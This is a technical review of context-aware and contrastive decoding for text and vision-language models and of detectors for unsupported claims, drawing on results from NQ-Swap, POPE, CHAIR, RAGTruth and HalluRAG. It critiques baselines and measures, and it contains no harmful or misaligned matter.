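FactKB automatically measures whether a summary is consistent with its article. The method improved FactKB scores for all eight models on both collections. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for the conflict tests and α = 0.5 for summaries.

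The gains were largest for models that already made poor use of documents. LLaMA-30B answered fewer than a quarter of the NQ questions correctly even with a passage containing the answer. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, whose instruction training included NQ, scored 85.5% on it, and context-aware decoding lowered that to 82.5%. The same model gained only 4.1 points on NQ-Swap.

Sampling fewer unlikely tokens could also explain the summarization results, even if the contrast between the passes had no effect of its own. Shi and colleagues generated summaries by random sampling, and the adjustment often concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Sanchez and colleagues found that classifier-free guidance does this on average. A control that made the full pass's probabilities equally concentrated would separate the two effects. The conflict tests don't have this problem because the decoder always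 took the most likely token, and concentrating the probabilities doesn't change which token that is.

### Newer models and other documents

Tao and Agrawal ran context-aware decoding on three newer instruction-tuned models, with a prompt telling them to use only the supplied references. As well as NQ-Swap, they used documents that restate the right answer and "distractor" documents, which contain a similar but wrong detail and leave the right answer out. A third set, "helpful" documents, restates the right answer to questions that the model gets wrong without help. They scored answers by exact match and also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the meaning was right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages of correct answers were:

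| Documents | Ordinary, exact match | Context-aware, exact match | Ordinary, judged | Context-aware, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the answer | 77.6 | 60.4 | 89.6 | 75.6 |
| Distractor | 36.2 | 11.4 | 51.3 | 32.5 |
| Helpful | 51.9 | 53.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| NQ-Swap | 50.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| HotpotQA, with supporting passages | 43.4 | 53.6 | 86.4 | 80.0 |

The large gain on NQ-Swap has nearly disappeared. The judge's scores put it at about 2 points for two of the models and 6 for the third, Llama-3.1-70B. Ordinary decoding already follows the altered passage about half the time or more, so there is less to correct. The prompt may matter as much as the model. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a better prompt alone brought many models close to a perfect score on simple artificial conflicts. They ask whether some techniques for making models use documents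 only make up for poor prompts.

Documents that restate the answer are the more serious problem, because a good search engine should return them. With them, the method lowered accuracy for all three models on both measures. According to the judge, accuracy fell 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-70B. Exact match can also be misleading. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the method raised the exact-match score by 10 points, but the judge counted more correct answers without it. The method probably made answers shorter or closer to the expected wording without making them correct more often.

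Jiang and colleagues found even larger losses when they tested four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with α = 1 on four question-answering tests with correct documents. Exact match fell in every case. On NQ, Llama3-8B fell from 31.6% to 14.8%, although Shi and colleagues had found a gain on the same collection with an older LLaMA model. Accuracy fell even in the situation the method was designed for, where the model gets a question wrong without a document and is then given a correct one. On these questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.5% to 25.8%.

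Many of these errors came from ending the answer in the wrong place, not from choosing the wrong fact. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B answered "Sudan" and then kept copying the passage. Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Exact match marks both answers wrong. Jiang and colleagues trace these errors to the token that ends an answer, which has a contrast score like any other token. If a document makes stopping slightly more or less likely, the adjustment exaggerates the change, and the answer breaks off or runs on. Both effects enter the score, although neither depends on whether the document supports the answer.

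CUB (Context Utilisation Benchmark) compares seven techniques across up to nine models and separates three kinds of document. Gold documents contain the right answer, conflicting ones contradict the model's memory or the reference answer, and irrelevant ones should have no effect. An answer earns a point if it matches a gold or conflicting document, or if it stays the same as the model's answer without a document when the document is irrelevant. CUB doesn't test context-aware decoding itself but two methods that developed from it. COIECD (contextual information-entropy constraint decoding) looks for conflicts between the passes and tries to resolve them in the document's favour. ACD (adaptive contrastive decoding) weights the passes by how uncertain each one is, so that an unhelpful document counts for less. On NQ, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored as follows:

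| Method | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 81.4 | 59.9 | 43.8 | 61.7 |
| COIECD | 79.7 | 61.6 | 36.8 | 59.4 |
| ACD | 80.1 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 64.2 |

COIECD follows conflicting documents slightly more often than ACD but is also more easily misled by irrelevant ones. Hagström and colleagues found similar trade-offs among the other techniques, which included fine-tuning and changes to the model's attention, and none was best for all three kinds of document. Some of the documents labelled irrelevant were probably useful. For 14% of those in NQ, at least five of the nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the document.

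The results for longer answers are better. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, replicated context-aware decoding on Llama 3.1 8B with α = 0.9, supplying short factual claims instead of whole passages. On ASQA, which has ambiguous questions with several right answers, the share of right answers that appeared in the response rose from 52.5% to 56.2%. This measure doesn't show whether the method reduced invented claims. On QAMParI, where each question has a list of answers, the F1 score rose from 13.5 to 17.5. But when the task was to name people born in a given city, the share of claims that a web search confirmed went from 65.9% to 63.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. He, Yen and colleagues got better results on all three tasks by training the same model to keep to the supplied claims. This also avoids the second pass,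 which makes context-aware decoding take about twice the computation of ordinary decoding.

Results for summarization are also mixed. Tao and Agrawal scored summaries of dialogues with AlignScore, another automatic measure of consistency with the source. Context-aware decoding raised the score by 2 to 3 points for the two Llama models and lowered it by about 4 points for Ministral-3-8B.

Newer decoders are designed to keep the benefits by adjusting less. AdaCAD replaces the fixed α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the passes, so it changes almost nothing where they agree. For Llama-3.1-8B with documents that restate the answer, it scored 80.0% exact match, against 77.6% for ordinary decoding and 60.4% for the original method. Tao and Agrawal's own decoder mostly avoids subtraction. When the passes agree and the degraded pass is confident, it uses the degraded pass. Otherwise it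 uses the full pass if that is confident enough, and a contrastive decoder if it isn't. The contrastive decoder chose only 1–2% of the tokens. Removing it made almost no difference in a test on 100 examples of each of four kinds, so most of the benefit came from choosing which pass to use.

### What a decoder's gain shows about a detector

The gains on NQ-Swap show that the contrast score carries information about what a document contains. Adding only this score to the full pass made LLaMA-30B give the document's answer almost four times as often. In those cases, the document's answer must usually have had a higher contrast score than the one the model remembered.

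However, NQ-Swap is an unusually favourable test. Its documents give random names as answers, which the model is very unlikely to predict without the document. The assumption that supported claims need the source therefore holds by design, and the test has no cases like Berlin, where the document restates an answer the model already knows. In those cases, the decoder makes the output worse.

Even if a score always improved a decoder's text, that wouldn't prove it could rank claims. A decoder compares candidate words that follow the same prefix, while a detector has to compare words from different sentences and different answers. Suppose that the supported word scores 0.1 and the unsupported one −0.9 in one sentence, and that they score 3.0 and 2.0 in another. The supported word has an advantage of 1 in both sentences, so adding the score helps the decoder both times. But if the model writes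 the supported word in the first sentence and the unsupported one in the second, their scores are 0.1 and 2.0, and a detector that flags the lower score will flag the supported word.

The steel and iron example is worse for a detector, because no threshold works for both documents. "Iron" scores 0.81 and "steel" scores −0.37 with either document, although each document supports a different word. Using the score for decoding also makes it less useful for monitoring. The decoder favors words with high scores, so the mistakes it introduces will tend to have high scores too, as "iron" does when it is wrong.

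Benchmarks also differ in what they count as success. NQ-Swap rewards answers that the document supports but that are false. Jiang and colleagues include tests that pair a misleading document with a question the model can answer correctly from memory, and these reward the true answer that the document doesn't support. Their decoder, which can shift back towards the degraded pass, raised accuracy on these tests from at most about 5% to between 16% and 33% by contradicting the document. A true answer produced this way is still a confabulation if it is presented as coming from the document.

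For that decoder, Jiang and colleagues needed a signal that separates cases where the document is right and the model's memory is wrong from the reverse. Checking whether the two passes had different top tokens worked barely better than chance. Checking for a large Jensen–Shannon divergence worked somewhat better, and comparing how confident the passes were worked best. These signals were tested for deciding whether to trust the document, not whether the document supports a claim, so the results are only indirect evidence about a monitor. Still, they suggest that how much the passes disagree is a poor guide to which one is right.

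The decoders' failures don't rule out a useful detector either. A monitor can't cut "Alexander Fleming" short or let an answer run on, and it doesn't need a well-chosen α. These problems may account for much of the loss in the decoders' worst results.

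## Image decoders and the experiments that removed the contrast

Decoders for images rest on the same assumption as decoders for documents. *MAD* (2026) states it for pictures by saying that hallucinated words should have similar logits with and without the picture. ("Hallucinated" means the same here as "confabulated", so a hallucinated object is one that the answer mentions but the picture doesn't show.) Researchers have tested this idea unusually directly on images by replacing the contrast with a constant or with random noise and checking whether the benefit remained.

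### How the decoders degrade the image

Visual contrastive decoding adds random noise to the picture. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, illustrate the effect with a photograph of a black banana. As the noise increases, "black" becomes less likely and "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas in text, become more likely. With noisy pictures, models also hallucinated more objects that are common in the training images or that often appear alongside objects in the picture. The decoder subtracts the model's output for the noisy picture using the same formula as context-aware decoding, usually with α = 1.

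Instruction contrastive decoding leaves the picture intact and changes the prompt. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which the second prompt describes the model as "a confused objects detector" that gives a fuzzy impression of the image. Both passes therefore have the same source, and the difference between them measures sensitivity to the instruction. It isn't obvious why that sensitivity should be low for an object that the picture doesn't show.

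Self-introspective decoding changes the computation instead of the input. LLaVA-1.5, the model used in most of these experiments, represents a picture as 576 visual tokens. An early layer gives each token an attention weight, which determines how much it contributes to the next word. In later layers, the second pass keeps only the visual tokens with the lowest weights (100 in the tests by Chen and colleagues), so it loses the parts of the picture that would normally matter most.

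*CRoPS* (2026) argues that a single degraded pass may miss some causes of hallucination, so it subtracts several such passes, each with its own weight. This helps only if the passes differ enough from one another.

### The plausibility constraint and the two main tests

All three methods normally include the plausibility constraint from text-only contrastive decoding. It keeps a token only if its full-pass probability is at least β times that of the most likely token, where β is usually 0.1. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which this constraint improves accuracy without any contrast. When asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5 gave "No", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Random sampling would therefore be wrong 8.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and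 the model always answers "No".

Most of the evidence comes from two tests. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is present. The other half name an absent object that is random, common ("popular"), or likely to appear with the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). Of the 27,000 questions, 9,000 use pictures from COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object.

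CHAIR (Captioning Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) tests image descriptions by finding the names of objects in a caption and comparing them with the image's labels. CHAIR-I is the percentage of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR-S is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object. Lower scores are better, but a model can also lower them by writing shorter captions that name fewer objects.

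In the first tests of visual contrastive decoding, Leng and colleagues ran three models on POPE and found gains of up to 5.8 points in accuracy and 7.4 in F1. On COCO questions whose absent objects were chosen at random, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 rose from 83.3% to 87.7%. However, they compared the method with random sampling, which makes avoidable errors on yes-or-no questions, as in the cell phone example.

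### Decoders that vary the adjustment

Two later decoders measure the distance between passes. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, remove the picture altogether and compare the next-token distributions using the Hellinger distance, which also measures conditioning sensitivity. Later in LLaVA's captions, the average distance was smaller and hallucinated objects were more frequent. Because both changed with position, these trends don't show that a word with a small distance is more likely to be hallucinated than another word at the same position. The paper also notes that small distances are normal for prepositions and for predictable endings such as the "butter" in "peanut butter".

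Their decoder, M3ID, multiplies the contrast score by a weight that grows with position, e^(λt) − 1 for token number t. With λ = 0.02, the weight is about 0.2 at the tenth token and 6.4 at the hundredth. The distance is the reason for the growing weight, but it doesn't determine when the decoder intervenes. The decoder adjusts the scores only when the full pass's top token has a probability no higher than a threshold (0.3 in the best setting).

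M3ID lowered CHAIR-S from 18.5 to 13.2 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, compared with low-temperature sampling. Too strong an adjustment made captions less complete. With λ = 0.1, the smaller LLaVA mentioned 45.5% of the labelled objects, down from 53.5%. Favero and colleagues give the example of a man with a dog on a leash, where the decoder may leave out the man because the text already makes him predictable. As with Berlin, the claim that he is there is supported but has a low contrast score.

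*CATCH* by Kan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CATCH*, does use distances to decide what to do. For each token, it goes through these steps:

1. It divides the picture into two complementary parts with a segmentation model, and runs the language model on the whole picture, on each part, and with no picture.
2. It computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the no-picture pass and each of the other three.
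3. It selects the part with the larger divergence, on the assumption that this part contains the details relevant to the next word.
4. If that part's divergence is also larger than the whole picture's, it subtracts the whole picture's scores from the part's. Otherwise it uses the part's scores to reinforce the whole picture's.

In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a person as holding a "phone", though the object was a sandwich. Removing irrelevant parts of the picture made "sandwich" more likely. Kan and colleagues blame this kind of hallucination on too much visual information, so their method subtracts the pass with the whole picture. In 1,000 COCO examples, they also found that hiding the relevant details made the next-token distribution almost the same as with no picture. This supports using the distance to find the relevant part of a picture, but it doesn't test whether a large distance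 means the word is correct.

Kan and colleagues reported that CATCH raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial COCO questions from 76.2% to 83.2%, and improved its CHAIR results by 45.8%.

### A push towards "yes"

Yin and colleagues repeated some of the tests with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. With greedy decoding alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.1% on COCO questions whose absent objects were chosen at random, close to the 87.7% that Leng and colleagues got with visual contrastive decoding and sampling. On the adversarial questions it scored 83.6%, slightly higher than the score with CATCH. The papers' test conditions may differ in other ways, but much of the reported improvement could come from the choice of baseline.

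With greedy decoding for every method, the contrast helped on some questions and hurt on others:

| Method | COCO, random: accuracy (%) | COCO, random: "yes" answers (%) | GQA, adversarial: accuracy (%) | GQA, adversarial: "yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Visual contrast | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| Self-introspective contrast | 87.9 | 42.3 | 79.9 | 57.8 |

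Both methods produced more "yes" answers on both COCO and GQA, another of the picture collections in POPE. The correct answer is "yes" for 50% of the questions, so this helped on COCO, where the model answered "yes" too rarely, and hurt on GQA, where it already answered "yes" too often. Yin and colleagues attribute the increase to the degraded pass. With a noisy picture, the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions, and subtracting a pass that is biased towards "no" makes "yes" more likely.

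Two crude replacements used no degraded pass. On the same COCO questions, adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible scored 87.6%, and changing the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close scored 89.6%.

M3ID's results on POPE fit the same explanation, although the answers shifted in the opposite direction. The older LLaVA model in that study answered "yes" 83.7% of the time. M3ID reduced this to 61.8%, and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 77.5%.

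With random sampling, the plausibility constraint accounted for much of the gain from visual contrastive decoding. On GQA questions with random absent objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 2.8 points from the full method and 1.6 from the constraint alone. On adversarial questions, it gained 1.3 points from the full method and 1.2 from the constraint alone. In captions, the contrast increased hallucination. CHAIR-S rose from 21.6 with greedy decoding to 25.4 when Yin and colleagues added the visual contrast.

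Yin and colleagues conclude that the gains are unrelated to reducing hallucination. Their replacements show that POPE accuracy can't establish that a method reduces hallucination. But two methods can have the same accuracy while changing different answers, so the contrast could still have picked out some hallucinations.

### Measuring the shift question by question

In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested this possibility in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 9,000 COCO questions in POPE and recorded each pass's margin, which is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". When α = 1, the contrast adds a shift equal to the full pass's margin minus the degraded pass's margin. This is the same as the contrast score of "Yes" minus that of "No".

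If the contrast detected hallucinations, the shift would be lower when the model wrongly said "yes" than when it did so correctly. The model gave 3,453 correct "yes" answers and about 260 hallucinated ones. At the output layer, the results were:

| | Visual | Instruction | Self-introspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for hallucinated against correct "yes" answers | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.49–0.55 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.66–0.72 |
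| Mean shift, hallucinated answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Mean shift, correct answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Hallucinated answers pushed towards "yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |

The shift from the noisy picture is barely distinguishable from guessing. It raises the log-odds of "yes" by more than 3 for both correct and hallucinated answers. Instruction contrast usually shifts hallucinated answers in the right direction, but a shift of −0.17 will rarely change an answer when the median margin is 3.16.

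Self-introspective contrast is more interesting for a monitor than for a decoder. Bendre and colleagues object that it pushes most hallucinated answers towards "yes", which is a serious fault in a decoder. A monitor only requires the shifts to be lower for hallucinated answers than for correct ones, and an AUROC of 0.691 means that they often are. The signal is still weak. If the shifts in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the hallucinated answers would also flag about 24% of the correct ones. With these group sizes, only about one in seven flagged answers would be hallucinated.

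They also followed the shift through the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer, as if the computation had ended there. At every layer, whether an answer was hallucinated explained less than 1% of the variation in the shift for the visual contrast and less than 3% for the other two. These percentages are low partly because hallucinated answers are rare. Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.691 would correspond to about 3% here, but to about 11% if half the answers were hallucinated.

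A weak result could also mean that the test was insensitive, so Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift that should separate the two groups. They trained a presence probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the object is in the picture, and made the shift more negative the lower the probe's estimated probability that the object was present. This "oracle" reached an AUROC of 0.885 to 0.889. They then added small selective shifts to the real ones to find the smallest that the test could detect. The methods' own shifts were on average 9 to 24 times larger than this minimum. The test could therefore have detected a much smaller selective effect, so insensitivity is unlikely to explain the near-chance result for the noisy picture.

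### Why the contrast loses the information

The presence probe also shows that the model has the information it needs. In the full pass, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.958 by layer 8 of 32. The average shift from the noisy picture stayed close to zero until layer 12, peaked at layer 19 and then mostly reversed. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that this delay isn't decisive, because a late shift could still carry the right information.

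They propose that this happens because the degraded pass also contains the information. At the output layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.777 with the noisy picture, 0.799 with only the least attended visual tokens and 0.940 with the misleading instruction. If both passes encode that a chair is present, subtracting one from the other cancels much of that signal.

This explanation is convincing for instruction contrast, which leaves the picture untouched, but less complete for the other two methods. An AUROC of 0.777 is well below 0.958, so the noise destroys some of the information, and some difference should remain after subtraction. Cancellation also doesn't explain the order of the results. The visual and self-introspective methods preserve about the same amount of information in the degraded pass, yet one separates the answers much better than the other. Instruction contrast preserves the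 most and still does better than the noisy picture. Part of the problem may be that a probe can find information in activations that has little effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No".

### Replacing the contrast

If varying the shift from question to question is useful, giving every question the same shift should lower accuracy. Bendre and colleagues tested this by replacing each method's shifts with their average. Greedy decoding without any shift scored about 85.5%.

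| POPE accuracy on COCO (%) | Visual | Instruction | Self-introspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual shift for each question | 85.04 | 85.04 | 85.89 |
| Average shift for every question | 86.48 | 84.93 | 86.43 |

Each method's own average did better than the method itself in two cases and slightly worse in the third. The best constant, +0.84, reached 86.86%, against 85.49% for greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues chose that constant using the test questions but left α at 1 for the contrastive methods, so comparing it with those methods slightly favors the constant. The comparison with each method's own average doesn't have this problem. A constant helps because the model answers "yes" too rarely on these questions.

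For captions, they asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer models to describe 500 COCO pictures. These are the CHAIR-S scores, with β = 0.1 wherever the constraint applies:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrast and constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective contrast and constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
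| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

For the two newer models, the constraint alone worked nearly as well as greedy decoding, and adding either contrast made the captions worse. For the older LLaVA, however, self-introspective contrast did somewhat better than the constraint alone, but still worse than greedy decoding.

Bendre and colleagues attribute these gains to the constraint making sampling close to greedy decoding. They measured the share of distinct tokens across an answer and the greedy answer that appeared in both. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this overlap rose from 0.34 without the constraint to 0.97 at β = 1, where sampling is nearly greedy. At the usual β of 0.1 it was only 0.41, so the constraint probably helps mostly by removing very unlikely words, while leaving the text quite different from greedy output.

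Another experiment kept the constraint but replaced the contrast with Gaussian noise that had a similar mean and spread. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual contrast gave a CHAIR-S of 57.2, and its matched noise gave 51.4. The self-introspective contrast gave 51.8, and its matched noise gave 51.5. The visual contrast therefore did worse than noise that contains no information about the picture.

One of their analyses is less convincing. They counted how often the contrast raised the logits of object names in the captions. With LLaVA-1.5-7B and the visual contrast, it did so for 61.1% of real objects and 66.5% of hallucinated ones. They conclude that the contrast strengthens hallucinations more often than it suppresses them. But raising a word's logit doesn't make the word more likely if the logits of its competitors rise just as much. They would need to compare each object with the alternatives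 at the same position, as they did in the yes-or-no analysis by subtracting the logit of "No".

The study's layer analysis also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark, where the whole decision is a single word. CHAIR covers only 80 object categories and a fixed list of synonyms, so it misses every other kind of hallucination, including wrong colours and positions.

### Later tests

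In November 2026, Chen and colleagues published some evidence in favour of the contrast, from a test that compares competing objects directly. Each of its 2,000 main questions shows a COCO picture and five options, one of them present and four absent. They computed how much the contrast raised the logit of the present object and subtracted the average rise for the four absent ones. A positive result means the contrast favours the right answer.

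The test also included attentional vision calibration (AvisC), whose degraded pass keeps the visual tokens with unusually high attention weights and sets the rest to zero. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Method | Questions where the contrast favours the right object (%) | Accuracy, α = 1 (%) | Accuracy, α = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Visual | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
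| Instruction | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| Self-introspective | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

The poor result for the noisy picture agrees with Bendre and colleagues' analysis, but the other three methods do much better than that analysis would suggest. The AvisC results also show why counting raised logits is misleading. In the questions it corrected, AvisC raised the logit of the right object by an average of 17.4 and that of the strongest wrong object by 16.2, so the right object gained 1.2 on the wrong one.

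These results don't show whether the contrast adds information about the picture, because the baseline is again random sampling. Suppose the full pass puts the right object ahead of a wrong one by 2 logits, and the degraded pass, which is less certain about everything, puts it ahead by 1. The contrast increases the lead to 3. If these were the only two options, the chance of sampling the right answer would rise from 88% to 95%. But when the full pass puts the wrong object ahead, the same process increases the wrong object's lead. In both cases, the contrast only raises the probability of the object that the full pass already ranked first, which greedy decoding would have chosen anyway.

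The direction of the contrast also depends on the model and the type of question. Instruction contrast favoured the right object in 93.6% of questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, but in 5.6% with InstructBLIP-13B. When Chen and colleagues gave InstructBLIP-13B questions with several correct options, the figure was 86.0%. A monitor that worked on one model and type of question could therefore rank answers in the wrong order on another.

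Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, used a stronger baseline for captions, beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step rather than sampling at random. Their decoder, SAFE, replaces the visual features with zeros in the degraded pass and penalizes words with low contrast scores. For LLaVA-1.5, it lowered CHAIR-S from 56.2 to 53.0, but it also shortened the captions from an average of 102.6 words to 95.3. Dividing CHAIR-S by caption length almost eliminated the difference (0.62 against 0.60). On MMHal-Bench, where a GPT-based judge scores answers to open questions, SAFE did far better than beam search (3.55 against 1.49). That test has only 96 questions and one judge, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it may reward cautious answers.

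Zhao and colleagues also tested the contrast score as a detector, using CHAIR to label the words in captions. Its AUROC was 0.588 on 50 pictures and 0.574 on 100. Pooling the scores by sentence lowered it to 0.464. They report that the contrast score beat two signals that need only the full pass, the entropy of the next-token distribution (0.380) and the probability of the top token (0.401). But an AUROC below 0.5 means a signal tends to rank items in the wrong order. If reversed, these two signals would score 0.620 and 0.599, both better than the contrast score, although this would need checking on new pictures.

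The comparison may also be unfair to the contrast score. The 100 captions contained 9,397 scored tokens, about 94 each, so the test evidently included nearly every word. Function words such as "the" and "of" have low contrast scores but can't be hallucinated objects, so they count as false alarms. Comparing hallucinated objects only with real ones would be a better test. In LLaVA's captions, the average score also fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second, so a single threshold would treat early and late words differently. With InstructBLIP, the score was close to zero throughout, so it would give a detector almost no signal.

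## Detectors tested against human labels of unsupported text

The caption tests covered only 80 kinds of object. For text written from documents, human annotators have marked the unsupported words, which allows a more direct test of whether conditioning sensitivity can find them. On these labels, detectors that need no training have reached AUROCs of about 0.74 to 0.86, and trained ones have passed 0.9. These detectors don't rely on the contrast score alone, and much of their performance could come from other signals.

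### Early measures for summaries and translations

CoCo, which Xie and colleagues introduced in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (2021), scores how consistent a summary is with its article. A program picks out the key tokens of the summary and masks the parts of the article that correspond to them. A scoring model then reads the summary with the original article and again with the masked one. The score is the average drop in probability:

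CoCo = mean over key tokens of [p(t | article, prefix) − p(t | masked article, prefix)].

Using only key tokens stops words like "the" from diluting the average. Subtracting probabilities instead of their logarithms gives less weight to invented details with low probabilities. For example, a detail whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a contrast score of 2.3 but a CoCo value of only 0.009.

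Masking is also more selective than deletion. If an article praises an engineer but never mentions a medal, there may be nothing to mask, in which case an invented medal would correctly score near zero. The summary that wrongly put a power station in Swansea would still score high, because the article contains the word "Swansea". *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (2021) proposed adapting CoCo to long answers written from retrieved documents.

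Sarti and colleagues used a similar comparison in machine translation in 2023 to find translated words that depend on earlier sentences. For example, the right French pronoun for "it" may depend on a noun in the previous sentence. Their framework, PECoRe, compares the model's predictions with and without the earlier sentences, selects the words whose predictions change, and traces each one back to the context that influenced it. This dependence doesn't show that the context supports the word, since a model can rely on the previous sentence and still choose the wrong pronoun.

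### What RAGTruth and HalluRAG count as unsupported

Most recent detectors for answers based on retrieved documents use one or both of two labelled collections, which differ in more than size:

| | RAGTruth | HalluRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 17,790 responses from six models | 19,731 labelled sentences from three models |
| Tasks | Everyday questions, business overviews, news summaries | Questions about recent facts from Wikipedia |
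| Labelled by | Two people per response | GPT-4o |
| Unit | Any span of words | Sentence |

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects to mark every span that contradicted the supplied material or added something to it. Pairs of annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, so the labels limit how accurate a detector of exact spans can appear. A third review settled large disagreements.

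Niu and colleagues count a detail that is missing from the source, such as the name of a local police officer, as a hallucination even if it may be true, and they flag these cases separately. The labels therefore record whether the source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true, which is what a test of confabulation needs.

Additions were much more common than contradictions, but contradictions are harder for the contrast score to detect. In one example, the source says that 3D ultrasound scans are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, with the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The response recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The wrong numbers come straight from the source, so they should score high.

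Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, chose Wikipedia sentences whose references all dated from after 22 February 2024, so the answering models, from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, couldn't have learned these facts in training. As with NQ-Swap, this leaves out cases like Berlin and makes HalluRAG a favourable test of sensitivity to the source. Each question appears once with a passage that contains the answer and once with unrelated text.

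GPT-4o labelled each sentence by deciding whether it conflicted with the passage, whether the passage supported it, whether it contained factual information and whether it failed to give a clear answer. Its labels matched human ones on 97.8% of 274 sentences. The rules for combining the four decisions count "I don't know" as correct when the passage lacks the answer, but as a hallucination when the passage contains it. The second label is unusual because such a refusal fails to use the passage but doesn't invent anything.

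### LUMINA, a score without training

LUMINA, the detector that Yeh and colleagues built, combines conditioning sensitivity with a second signal. For each token, it computes

hallucination score = λ · I − (1 − λ) · E.

E is the distance between the model's next-token distribution with the retrieved documents and its distribution with random ones. I is meant to measure how much the model uses what it learned in training. Yeh and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which weights E and I equally, and average the token scores over the whole response.

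The distance E is the maximum mean discrepancy. With the similarity measure that Yeh and colleagues use, it simplifies to

E = ½ ‖Σ P(t) e(t) − Σ Q(t) e(t)‖²,

where e(t) is the embedding of token t scaled to length 1. In other words, it compares the average embedding of the tokens expected in each pass.

To compute I, the program applies the logit lens at every layer of the full pass. It measures how far the probability of the eventual top token is from its final value, giving more weight to later layers and to layers with confident predictions. I is high if the prediction settles late. Yeh and colleagues interpret a high I as a sign that later layers added knowledge from training, but those layers could also have added information from the document. Their tests support this interpretation on average, because I was higher for answers written without documents.

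As a final adjustment, the program multiplies I by the probability of the written token divided by that of the top token, which can make unlikely errors harder to detect. Suppose the full pass gives the correct year, "1932", a probability of 0.60 and "1931" a probability of 0.02, and the model writes "1931". E is the same for either year, but I falls to a thirtieth of its value, so the wrong year gets a lower hallucination score than the right one would have.

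Yeh and colleagues compared LUMINA with several detectors that don't need a degraded pass. One used entropy, divided by the length of the response. Another, ReDeEP, compares each written token with the document words that the model attends to, and also measures how much certain layers change the prediction. The AUROCs were:

| Answering model | LUMINA, RAGTruth | Entropy, RAGTruth | ReDeEP, RAGTruth | LUMINA, HalluRAG | Entropy, HalluRAG | ReDeEP, HalluRAG |
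|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The HalluRAG results are less certain than they look. The precision and recall that Yeh and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of only 79 answers per model, of which 20, 12 and 10 were hallucinated. If so, the AUROC of 0.99 rests on ten hallucinated answers. Yeh and colleagues also used only questions that the passage could answer, and HalluRAG counts a refusal to answer these as a hallucination. Once a refusal has begun, it probably continues in much the same way when a random document replaces the passage, so some of what LUMINA detects may be refusals rather than invented facts.

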